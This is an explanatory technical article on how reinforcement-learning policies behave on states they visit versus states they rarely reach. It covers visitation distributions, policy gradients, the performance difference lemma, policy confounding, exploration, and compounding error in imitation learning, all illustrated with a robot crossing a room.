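# How a policy behaves on the states it visits and on the states it rarely reaches

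## Policies, states and what it means to behave consistently

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state a system can be in. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The controller of a walking robot and the planner of a self-driving car are policies, and so is a language model if each next word counts as an action.

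Unlike an image classifier's outputs, a policy's outputs affect its later inputs. A classifier gets the same next photograph however it labels the current one, but a robot that steers left then sees what lies on the left. Over many steps, the states a policy visits depend on the policy itself, and they are often a tiny fraction of the possible states. Training tends to concentrate on the visited states, as do most tests. The same policy may act differently in the remaining states.

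### A robot crossing a room

A small robot has to cross a room from the door to a charging dock. The floor is divided into fifteen squares, in three rows of five running west to east. The robot starts at the western end of the middle row, and the dock is at the eastern end. The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are to move one square north, south, east or west. It earns a reward of 1 for the move that brings it to the dock and nothing for any other move. Once at the dock, it stays there.

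The standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it with five parts: the states, the actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1. Each run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in that run. The return of a run is its total reward, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step that came before it. The horizon is the number of steps in a run. When runs have no fixed end, 1/(1 − γ) serves as an "effective horizon", a rough guide to how far ahead rewards still count. For example, when γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps.

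Suppose the policy sends the robot east on every square of the middle row, and leave open what it does on the other ten squares. The reward comes on the fourth move, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9³, or 0.729. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy, so the starting square has value 0.729 and the square next to the dock has value 1. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. For a first step north from the starting square, Q depends on what the policy does in the northern row. If it sends the robot straight back, the detour adds two moves and Q is 0.9⁵, about 0.59. If it drives the robot into the wall forever, Q is 0. The value of the starting square is 0.729 in both cases, because a robot that follows this policy never steps north.

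The visitation distribution records how often a policy meets each state when it acts for itself. In the discounted form that Chen and colleagues use, it is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

Here s is a state and sₜ is the state at step t, counting from 0. P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the policy is in s at step t, allowing for chance in the starting state, the policy's choices and the world. The factor γᵗ gives later visits less weight, and Σₜ sums over all steps. The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ makes the d(s) of all states add up to 1. For the robot, d is 0.1 on the starting square, then 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729 on the next three. The dock gets the remaining 0.6561 because the robot stays there, and the other ten squares get zero. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler version, the frequency of each state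 averaged over time steps.

### Three regions of the state space

On a real floor, the robot's wheels can skid. Suppose this happens on one move in a thousand, and the robot lands one square to the north or south instead of moving ahead. About 0.4% of crossings now include a skid, so the side squares no longer have probability zero, though the robot still rarely reaches them.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with a small threshold, α. On-trajectory states are those that the policy reaches with probability above α when it chooses its own actions from its usual starting point. Off-trajectory states are those that some other policy would reach with probability above α but this one does not. All other states are classed as unreachable. With α at 1%, all ten side squares are off-trajectory for the robot.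 With α at 0.01%, the squares on either side of its route become on-trajectory, although the robot and the room have not changed. The boundary therefore depends partly on the choice of α, so a claim about "off-trajectory behaviour" needs to specify the threshold.

Witty and colleagues call the first two regions "on-policy" and "off-policy". But "off-policy" has an older meaning in the field, learning from data that a different policy collected, so "on-trajectory" and "off-trajectory" are less likely to cause confusion. A looser name for the region a policy keeps to is its "trajectory manifold", because the visited states can be pictured as a thin sheet inside a far larger space.

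An agent can still end up in a state that its own actions could never lead to. In one illustration by Witty and colleagues, an agent on a grid must move one column to the right at every step, so it can never get to the corner above its starting point. Someone could still place it there, and from there it could reach the goal. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) define a state as reachable if some sequence of actions gives a non-zero chance of arriving in it during training. Their example of an unreachable state is the same task against a background of a new colour, since no action changes the background. In the room, the equivalent is a rug that somebody lays after training. The robot may well encounter the rug when it is in use, and Weltevrede and colleagues point out that even a policy that acts correctly in every reachable state can be arbitrarily bad in unreachable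 ones.

The ordinary test of a trained policy is to run it again from its usual start in the environment where it learned, which covers only on-trajectory states. Witty and colleagues call good performance on those states "repetition" and rank it as the weakest form of generalization.

### Unvisited states and unfamiliar states

The states a policy visits can differ from the states in its training data, which depend on who collected the data.

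In online reinforcement learning, the program collects its own data: it acts, records what happened, updates its policy and acts again. Many such programs store past experience, so that, as Levine and colleagues describe it, the current policy learns from the records of all its predecessors as well as its own. In offline reinforcement learning, the program gets a fixed dataset produced by some other, perhaps unknown, policy and cannot act until training is over. Behaviour cloning also starts from recorded data, but it needs no rewards. It uses supervised learning to train the policy to choose the expert's action in each recorded state. Chen and colleagues also study learning with a simulator that lets the program try any action in any state, so what it can learn about no longer depends on which states its policy visits.

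An off-distribution state is one that was rare or absent in the training data, whether or not the policy now visits it. This differs from an off-trajectory state, which may be common in the training data. Suppose the robot in the room learned online and spent its first thousand attempts wandering along the northern row before it found the direct route. The northern row is now off-trajectory, but the training data include many visits to it. Witty and colleagues warn that an evaluator without access to the training episodes cannot know whether an agent has already seen the off-trajectory states in the test.

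Cloning produces the reverse case. A person steers the robot across by remote control fifty times, always along the middle row, and a network learns to copy the person's moves. It copies them imperfectly and drifts into the northern row on many crossings. That row is on-trajectory for the clone, because it goes there regularly, but off-distribution, because the recordings contain nothing about it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the same mismatch in cars, where the recordings contain the states that expert driving leads to, but the learner's driving leads to others. In offline reinforcement learning the mismatch can arise without a mistake because, as Levine and colleagues observe, a policy can only do better than the recorded behaviour by acting differently from it, and different actions lead to different states.

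A policy trained on its own experience mostly visits familiar states when it runs, at least while the environment stays the same, but a policy trained on someone else's data may reach unfamiliar ones. A difference between the states of training or testing and the states of use is usually called distribution shift. Coverage is how well a dataset includes the states and actions that a given policy would produce, so it depends on the policy as well as the dataset. For example, the fifty recordings cover the person's route completely but the clone's route badly.

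Evaluation is similarly split, into open-loop and closed-loop tests. To test the clone in open loop, an engineer presents the recorded squares one at a time and counts how often the clone's move matches the person's. A wrong move loses one mark, but the next square still comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the robot makes the wrong move and has to continue from where it lands. Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable. But since the policy's actions have no effect on later states, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that these tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other agents or the ability to recover. They can also give a good policy a low score because, as Guan and colleagues note, a path that differs from the recorded one may be just as safe. Closed-loop tests run the policy on the states its own actions lead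 to, in a simulator or in the world, though a simulated result is only as good as the simulation. Either test can be used however the policy was trained, so a policy that learned offline can still be tested in closed loop.

### Four things that go by the name of variability

"Inconsistent" can mean several things when people say it of a policy, and a cure for one may do nothing for the rest.

Two copies of the robot trained with the same program but different random seeds (the numbers that fix the initial weights and the other random choices) may behave differently. One may pass a table in the middle of the room on the left and the other on the right. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained simulated walking robots in this way and found that separately trained copies held different postures and visited almost entirely separate sets of states. Humanoid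 robots trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, failed 3.9% of the time on their own runs, but 81.6% of the time when they took over in the middle of a run by another PPO-trained copy.

Policies cloned from the same data do not always disagree. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) cloned several networks from one dataset that listed the best action for every state, varying only the random seed. Some of the resulting policies behaved identically but relied on different features of the input. The researchers confirmed that the behavior was identical by computing each policy's induced Markov chain, which consists of the states the policy can reach from the start and the probabilities of moving between them. This computation follows only the actions the policy would choose, so two policies with the same chain could still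 act differently in states outside it.

A small training update can also change a policy's preferred action in many states, which is called policy churn. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measures the change in a single state as ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|, where π(a|s) and π′(a|s) are the probabilities of action a in state s before and after the update. This value ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 and is then averaged over a chosen distribution of states. In the paper's game-playing agents, the preferred action changed in roughly 10% of states at each update. The same formula can compare two retrained copies of a policy. In both uses, the average depends heavily on the chosen distribution, because two policies can agree on every state in one set and on none in another.

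A fixed policy can still give different outcomes on repeated runs, because it picks actions at random or because the environment responds differently each time. Gross and colleagues point out that such a policy can succeed or fail on any single run by luck, so one failure is weak evidence about it. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure this kind of variation by the spread of the middle half of the scores and the average of the worst runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "consistency" only for sameness under identical conditions, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses it to cover a similar trajectory as well as the same outcome.

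Finally, behaviour may change abruptly between similar states. For example, a robot might drive on when it is two metres from a wall but turn back when it is a centimetre further away. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* discusses this under "robustness", which concerns whether performance declines gracefully or collapses when conditions depart from normal. Witty and colleagues devised their three regions to study such changes in the video game Amidar, where one small alteration of the board cut an agent's reward by a factor of ten. An abrupt change can also be correct, since a robot at the top of a staircase may need to stop where it would have driven on a centimetre earlier.

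Variability is different from poor performance. A robot that drives into the same sofa on every run, in every retrained copy, after every update and from every nearby square shows none of the four kinds of variability, but it is useless. The two copies that pass the table on different sides disagree, but neither performs worse as a result. Chan and colleagues compared standard algorithms on simulated robots and video games and found that those with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. They measured reliability using scores, however, so two copies that earn equal scores by different routes count as agreeing. Schaul and colleagues compared actions instead and found that actions were still changing late in training, when performance no longer was.

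### From one set of states to another

Any test of a policy covers some set of states, and the people who rely on the result usually care about a different set. When can they use the policy's behaviour on the first set to predict its behaviour on the second?

Suppose the clone picks the right move everywhere except on the northern row, where it is always wrong. If 1% of the test states lie on that row, the clone scores 99%. If it then spends 30% of its time there in use, it is wrong 30% of the time. In general, if no state is more than C times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most C times the error rate in the test. Here C is 30. This bound is useful when the two sets of states overlap well and test errors are rare. If the test contains no northern squares, the clone scores 100%, but the bound doesn't apply because no value of C exists.

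Outside the overlap, the policy's behavior depends on how the learned rule extends to new states. A program that stores a separate entry for each square learns nothing about the northern row from the middle one. A neural network uses the same parameters for both, so practice on the middle row also changes what it does on the northern row, possibly for the better. Whether it reliably improves there depends on what training rewards and in which states.

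## Why training fixes behaviour mainly where the policy goes

Reinforcement learning changes a policy to raise its return, which depends only on what the policy does in the states it reaches. The policy gradient theorem makes this precise for a small training step, and the performance difference lemma does so for the difference in return between any two policies.

### The policy gradient

Many programs store a policy as a formula with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Policy gradient methods estimate the gradient, which is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the expected return fastest, and take a small step that way. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the policy its own parameters in this way and derived a general formula for the gradient. With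 J for the expected return from the usual start, it is

∇J = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The inner sum is the gain from shifting the action probabilities in state s, and the outer sum weights that gain by d(s), the share of visits that go to s.

The proof follows a parameter change through a run. The value of the starting state is the average of Q over the policy's actions there. Changing the parameters shifts the probabilities of those actions and also changes the values of the states that come next. The change in each of those values splits into the same two parts, and this repeats at every later step. The total change is therefore a sum with one local term per state, which comes from the shift in action probabilities there. Each term is multiplied by the discounted probability of being in that state, summed over all steps,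 which equals d(s)/(1 − γ).

Sutton and colleagues point out that the gradient has no term for the effect of the parameters on which states the policy visits, because Q already includes the consequences of going to other states. A program can therefore estimate the gradient by running its policy and averaging over the states it visits, but states it never visits add nothing to the estimate.

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. The formula still holds with A in place of Q, because the action probabilities in a state always sum to 1 and so their gradients cancel. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse a policy with a separate parameter for every pair of state and action, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. For such a policy the gradient for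 one parameter works out as

d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

It is zero if the policy never visits the state, if the policy never tries the action there, or if the action is exactly as good as the policy's average in that state. For the robot in the room, d is zero on the whole northern row, so no amount of training would change what the robot would do there.

Learning can also make a policy visit a state less often. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example with two states, i and j, where the policy at first spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. Gradient steps make it more likely to stay in i, which reduces visits to j and so slows learning there. The share of time in j falls as low as one in ten million, and the average reward plateaus for a long time before improving further.

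A variant called the natural policy gradient rescales the gradient, which cancels the visit weights when each state has its own parameters. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates. But the proof assumes exact gradients. A program that estimates advantages from its own runs still has to visit a state to learn which action is better there.

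### The performance difference lemma

The gradient describes small steps. For any two policies π and π′ with the same starting states, the performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford gives

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s, a),

where d′ is the visitation distribution of the new policy π′ and A is the advantage under the old policy π. To prove it, run the new policy and, at each step, add the reward to the discounted old value of the next state, then subtract the old value of the current state. On average the result is the advantage of the action just taken. When these results are discounted and added up over the run, the old values cancel in pairs, and what remains is the new return minus the old value of the starting state.

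The loss from changing a policy depends on how often the new policy visits the states where it changed, as the robot example shows. Here the old policy goes east along the middle row but, from the square north of the start, goes straight back south. As before, the detour north and back lowers the return from 0.729 to about 0.590, so the advantage of stepping north is about −0.139. The new policy differs only in the starting square, where it always steps north. Weighting by the old policy's visits gives an estimated loss of 0.139, since the old policy stands on the starting square only once. But the new policy returns there every second step and goes north again. Its discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the actual loss is 5.26 × 0.139, or about 0.729, which is the robot's entire return.

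Suppose instead that two policies give the same action probabilities in every state that either can reach from the start. Then they earn the same return, whatever they do elsewhere. The new policy acts as the old one would in each state it visits, and a policy's advantage averages zero over its own actions, so every term in the lemma is zero. If one of these policies is optimal from the usual start, so is the other. Weltevrede and colleagues conclude that an agent that trains and runs on a single task gains nothing from learning to act well in other states once it acts optimally in the states an optimal policy meets.

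There is always a policy that is optimal from every state at once, a classic result that Agarwal and colleagues cite. So a policy can behave well off the usual path without losing any return on it. But many other policies match this one only along that path, and the return from the usual start does not distinguish them from it.

The gradient weights states by how often the current policy visits them, but the gap to an optimal policy depends on how often the optimal policy visits them. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". If no change of actions would gain more than ε on average over the current policy's visits, the gap is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the largest ratio of optimal to current visits in any state. When an optimal policy passes through a state that the current one never enters, that ratio is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the gap. Training can then stop improving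 the policy while its return is still far below the best possible.

### Ten states, four of them on the path

Suppose a task has ten states, and the trained route passes through four of them, one per step, and earns a reward of 1 at the end. Two copies of the policy trained with different random seeds take the same action in each of those four states. In each of the other six, a copy can take either of two actions. Training hasn't influenced that choice, so we can model it as a coin toss made once for each copy and state.

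On average, the copies disagree on half of the six states they never visit, which is 30% of all ten states. Weighted by visits, their disagreement is 0%, so their returns are identical.

Now suppose that at each step a copy has a 2% chance of slipping off the path in use, but no chance in training. Over four steps the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. After a slip, one of the two actions still leads to the reward and the other forfeits it. A copy that happens to have the right action in every state where it can land never fails, while one with the wrong action in all of them fails in 7.8% of runs. If a slip at each of the four steps leads to a different state, one copy in sixteen never fails, another one in sixteen fails in 7.8% of runs, and the average failure rate is 3.9%. Test runs without slips would not reveal these differences, however many were done.

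The ceiling of 7.8% comes from the slip rate. A copy started in an off-path state where it takes the wrong action fails every time. If the slips had also happened during training, each state they led to would have had about one-fiftieth as many visits as a state on the path. The gradient would then favour the right action there, but the policy would learn it slowly.

### Missing signal and indifference

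Two copies of a policy can disagree in a state because training gave them no signal about it or because the actions there are almost equally good. Neither a count of disagreements nor a measure of policy churn distinguishes between these causes.

In the north-western corner of the robot's room, the quickest way to the dock takes five moves whether the robot goes east or south first. One copy may go east and another south, a case of indifference in which neither loses anything. But if training runs never reach the corner, a copy may also drive north into the wall there forever, for a return of 0 instead of 0.656. Arbitrary behaviour caused by this lack of training is dangerous in any state where the choice of action matters and where something other than the policy, such as a skid or a new starting point, can put the robot.

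Small differences between actions matter more when they recur at every step. By the lemma, if each of a policy's actions is at most ε worse than a good policy's, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.01 per step can add up to 0.1.

A simulator can help to separate the two causes, because we can place the robot in the disputed state, try each action and compare the returns. Equal returns are reassuring only if the robot follows a competent policy after the first action. If its policy drives into a wall from every northern square, east and west both score 0 there and look equally good. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states with the same problem. In each state, two actions lead left and one leads right, towards the goal. With 50 states, a policy that picks actions uniformly at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal from the far left. Until it reaches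 the goal, every action appears to be worth the same, so any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

### What shared parameters carry to unvisited states

The main objection to the argument is that a neural network, unlike a table, shares its parameters between states. A robot that has learned to head for the dock from four squares might well do so from a fifth. The return from the usual start still doesn't measure whether it does, but the network may have found a rule that works from all five.

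*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The state is a list of D numbers. At each step, a fixed matrix transforms the state, and the controller adds a push, which it computes by multiplying the state by a second matrix, K. The same entries of K therefore determine the push in every state. The goal is to minimise the sum of the squared sizes of the states in a run, so the best controller cancels the motion and brings the state to zero in one step.

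Razin and colleagues trained a controller from starting states that left some directions of the state space uncovered. Infinitely many controller matrices K then minimise the training objective. They agree on the starting states used in training but can differ arbitrarily in the uncovered directions. The matrix that the gradient steps produce depends on the states that come up during training. If K starts at zero, the controller never learns any response to a state perpendicular to all the states that came up. In some systems, the state never leaves the directions of the starting states, so what the controller learns does not carry over to the uncovered directions.

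Another system cycles the state through all D directions when the controller does nothing. After training from a single start over H steps, the error from the other starting directions is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² of what it would be if the controller did not respond to them. With D = 5, that bound is about 10% for a run of 20 steps and 0.6% for a run of 100. The finished controller never visits those directions, since it brings its starting state to zero immediately. It handles them well because the first training runs, before it had learned anything, passed through them, so they are within its training distribution.

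The theorems cover linear systems in which pushes are not penalised, though Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with non-linear systems and neural networks. The theorems only partly support the objection. Sharing can extend good behaviour beyond the final path, but in these systems it did so only to the extent that the states visited in training varied.

Sharing parameters across states can also force a compromise. A small network may be unable to act well in every state, and the best policy then depends on how much weight each state gets. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (Mambelli, Bongers and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two states and a restricted set of policies, in which each state has a different best policy. In such cases, extra training on states off the policy's usual path can lower its return on that path.

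### Rules that hold only on the usual path

A network may also learn a rule that works perfectly on the path it trained on but fails beside it. In the room, the robot's position consists of a column and a row. If the robot trains only on the middle row, the row number never changes, so the network can ignore it and learn "always go east". That rule works as well as the correct one on the middle row, but on the northern row it takes the robot past the dock and into the far wall.

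The policy itself can create such regularities. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and illustrate it with a maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end gives a reward of +1; the other gives -1. The signal then disappears, and at first the agent has to remember it to choose correctly. Once the agent has settled on one route for green and another for purple, its location shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the colour and still choose correctly. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one route to the other. Trained agents could no longer pick the right goal, although every square they crossed was also in the original maze.

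Suau and colleagues prove that a policy never needs to take more variables into account for the states it visits than for all states, and that it sometimes needs fewer. In the maze, an agent needs both the signal and its location to predict rewards and next states everywhere, but location is enough after the first step in the states that the optimal policy visits. A network can drop the variables it doesn't need, including ones it relied on earlier in training. So parameter sharing, which was supposed to help in unvisited states, can also undo good behaviour that the policy once had there. A table with a separate entry for each state doesn't have this problem, because further training on the path doesn't change the entries for states off it.

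*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the misleading variable is easy to see. An agent has to reach the centre of a cross from the end of one arm. In training, each starting arm has its own background colour, so the colour perfectly predicts the correct move along the optimal routes, and a network can learn colours instead of positions. If the network trains on all the states it could reach in each coloured version, it sees the same colour with different correct moves, and colour alone no longer predicts the move.

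How the algorithm scores its samples also affects whether a network drops a variable. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) analyses a corridor where the agent must collect a key at one end and open a door at the other. An agent that picks the best action 90% of the time lacks the key on fewer than one in a thousand visits to the last square before the door. Moving right there has a Q of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so an update that uses Q directly reinforces "move right" on nearly every visit and learns nothing from a rare visit without the key. If the network's value estimate for that square depends only on location, the advantages are 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, so the rare visit affects the update much more than a common one.

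Updates that use advantages and updates that use Q are identical when averaged over unlimited data, and differ only because real batches are small. In Suau's three small grid worlds, agents that learned from advantages coped when forced off their usual paths, while agents that learned from Q did not. The benefit disappeared when the advantages were rescaled in each batch, as most versions of PPO do. A large advantage increases the effect of a visit on training, but the agent still has to make that visit.

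### What exploration and entropy bonuses change

Exploration means taking actions other than the ones the policy currently prefers. It adds some states off the policy's usual path to training, and it breaks regularities that hold only on that path. Suau and colleagues found that random actions throughout training kept agents competent on the ice, but similar noise was not enough in the corridor with the key. Stored experience from earlier policies has a similar effect for algorithms that can learn from it, as long as the store is large enough to include experience from when behaviour was more varied.

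An entropy bonus is extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. It keeps π(a|s) away from zero, so the policy continues to try alternatives and occasionally leaves its route. When two actions are equally good, the bonus favours an even split, which makes retrained copies more alike in their probabilities, even if they still take different actions on a given run. But the usual bonus applies only in states the policy visits, so it has no direct effect elsewhere. It also doesn't guarantee any particular amount of exploration.

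Agarwal and colleagues study a stronger penalty, which applies equally in every state and grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. They prove that, with this penalty, gradient updates bring the policy close to the best return in a bounded number of steps, provided that the starting states used in training cover the states an optimal policy visits. In a state that training never reaches, though, the penalty only pushes the policy towards choosing evenly among all actions, which keeps it from committing firmly to a wrong action but doesn't help it identify the right one.

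Changing where training runs begin is more direct. Kakade and Langford propose starting them from a broad spread of states. If the ten states of the earlier example are equally likely as starting points, any state's share of an optimal policy's visits is at most ten times its share of the starts. The ratio in their bound, which could otherwise be infinite, is therefore at most ten. This requires a simulator or some other way of placing the agent in chosen states. Weltevrede and colleagues get a similar effect without needing to place the agent. Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training run with a random number of exploratory steps and treats the state the agent reaches as the start.

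Explore-Go then discards the exploratory steps and trains only on what follows, because many algorithms estimate the value of an action partly from their own estimate for the next state. After an exploratory step, the next-state estimate may concern an action the program has never tried, so the network can learn a wrong value even for a state it has visited.

Heavier exploration can also change which behaviour works best. Near a cliff, a policy that sometimes moves at random does better to stay away from the edge, even if a policy that never moves at random could safely take the shortest route along it.

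## How small errors carry a policy away from familiar states

A clone trains on states the expert visited, but when it acts for itself, one wrong action can take it to a state that the recordings do not contain. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it further from the recorded states. This process is usually called compounding error, and much of the theory of imitation concerns how fast the resulting loss grows with the length of a run.

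### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the extra cost of a clone that disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, averaged over the states the expert visits. If a run has H steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε, which grows with the square of the horizon.

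The derivation is short for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. If the clone and the expert start in the same state and meet the same chance events, they visit the same states until the clone first disagrees. The measured error rate ε applies up to that point, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, or Hε. After the first disagreement the measured rate no longer applies, and the clone could incur a penalty of 1 on every remaining step, which is at most H in total. Multiplying the bound on the chance of a first error by the bound on the penalty that follows gives H²ε.

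Take a run of 100 steps with a reward of 1 per step, an error rate of 0.1%, and a clone that earns nothing from its first error onwards. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the expected loss in such a case as a sum over the step t at which the first error happens:

Σₜ 0.001 × 0.999ᵗ⁻¹ × (101 − t) ≈ 4.9, with t running from 1 to 100.

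If each error removed only one step of reward, the expected loss would be 0.1. Only 9.5% of runs contain an error, but those runs lose about 51 steps of reward on average. The bound is 10, roughly twice the true figure, because it assumes the first error loses the whole run's reward, while the average first error comes about halfway through. With 200 steps, the loss rises to 18.8, nearly four times as much. The growth eventually slows, since a run can't lose more than all its reward. At 1,000 steps, the loss is 368 and the bound is 1,000.

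The quadratic growth does not require a total breakdown after the first error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a problem in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output, as a language model does when it continues its own text. At the same error rate and length as above, their formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes instead of 0.1.

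### Asking the expert about the clone's own states

In the 2011 paper Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task. The program records the states and the expert's actions, and trains a first clone on them.
2. The clone performs the task and the program records the states it visits. In early rounds the expert may take over on some steps at random, because a poor clone wastes time in states that a better one would never enter.
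3. The expert labels each of these states with the action he or she would have taken there.
4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new clone on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, the program keeps the clone that does best in validation.

In the room with the charging dock, the person would mark the right move for each northern square the clone drifted into, and the next clone would train on those squares too.

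Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the H steps in an episode, measured on the states the policy itself visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The policy's expected cost is then at most uHε above the expert's. This follows from the performance difference lemma with the expert as the old policy, since the policy disagrees with the expert on Hε steps on average and each disagreement adds at most u.

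The bound is linear in H only if u stays small as runs get longer, so the expert must be able to recover from the policy's mistakes. If the expert can recover from any mistake in five steps, the bound for the 100-step example is 0.5. If some mistakes are irreversible, such as a robot driving down a staircase, u can be as large as H and the bound is quadratic again. Training on the states the clone visits makes errors there rarer but can't make them reversible.

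DAgger must also reduce ε, even though each new clone visits slightly different states from the last. Ross and colleagues treat this as online learning, where an algorithm chooses a policy in each round before that policy's error is measured. Here, each clone's error is measured in the states it visits itself. If the training loss is strongly convex, retraining on all past data keeps the clones' average error close to that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight, and at least one clone must do as well as the average. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to uH.

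Even the best policy in hindsight may be poor because, for example, a small network may be unable to reproduce the expert in all the recorded states, whatever its weights. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) calls this shortfall misspecification error and separates it from errors due to scarce data or imperfect optimisation, because neither more computation nor a better algorithm can reduce it.

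### The dispute over the horizon

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues instead bounded the loss of a learner that has only N recorded runs of an expert, in a task with a finite number of states |S|. They proved that cloning a deterministic expert loses at most about |S|H²/N, and that no method can do better in the worst case. If the horizon H doubles, the learner needs four times as many recordings to keep the same loss.

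The second result holds even for a learner that, like DAgger, can act in N runs and ask the expert about every state it reaches. The hard tasks have so many rare states that N runs are bound to miss some. When the learner later enters one of these, it has to guess the expert's action, and a wrong guess has lasting consequences. This is consistent with DAgger's linear bound, since u is of order H in tasks where the learner cannot recover from mistakes.

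Rajaraman and colleagues also found a weakness in the older argument. Ross and Bagnell had described a task in which a policy with error rate ε suffers a quadratic loss, but a program that clones a single expert run of that task copies the expert perfectly and loses nothing. The example showed how much an imperfect policy can lose, but not that cloning would produce such a policy.

The learner can do better than this limit if it knows the transition rule, for instance through an exact simulator. Rajaraman and colleagues' method for this case copies the expert in recorded states and, in unrecorded states, picks actions to match how often the expert visits each state. Its loss is at most about |S|H^1.5/N, so when the horizon doubles, keeping the same bound takes about 2.8 times as many recordings instead of four times as many.

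In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved a bound for cloning that does not grow with the horizon. The side-by-side argument helps to explain why this is consistent with the quadratic barrier. Let δ be the chance that the clone departs from a deterministic expert anywhere in a run, and let R be the largest total reward a run can yield. The clone's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most Rδ. Foster, Block and Misra train the clone with the logarithmic loss, summed over whole runs, which penalises it for giving low probability to the expert's actions. If the clone is one of M candidate policies that include the expert's, δ is of order log(M)/N after N recorded runs. If rewards are scaled so that R is 1 whatever the length of the run, the bound does not depend on the horizon H.

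In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, each step can earn a reward of up to 1, so R equals H. The expert may also follow a different rule at each step, so the learner has to fill in a separate table for each of the H steps, which makes log(M) proportional to H. Multiplying R by log(M) gives the quadratic barrier. The horizon-independent bound applies when the expert follows the same rule at every step and the total reward stays the same as runs get longer.

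With those assumptions, a longer run offers more chances to err, but each recording also contains more examples of the same rule. The error rate per step therefore falls roughly as 1/H, and the chance of an error somewhere in the run stays the same. The 100-step calculation instead assumed that the error rate stayed at 0.1% as the run grew. A real clone's error rate may fall this way if later steps resemble earlier ones, but if each stage needs a new skill, a longer task also gives the clone more to learn.

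### When actions are continuous

All these results count an action as either right or wrong. That makes sense for moves on a grid, but a clone almost never reproduces a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner with n examples gets within about 1/n of the right action but still differs from it with probability 1. Then δ is 1 and the horizon-independent bound is useless. We therefore need to know how large the deviations are and whether they grow.

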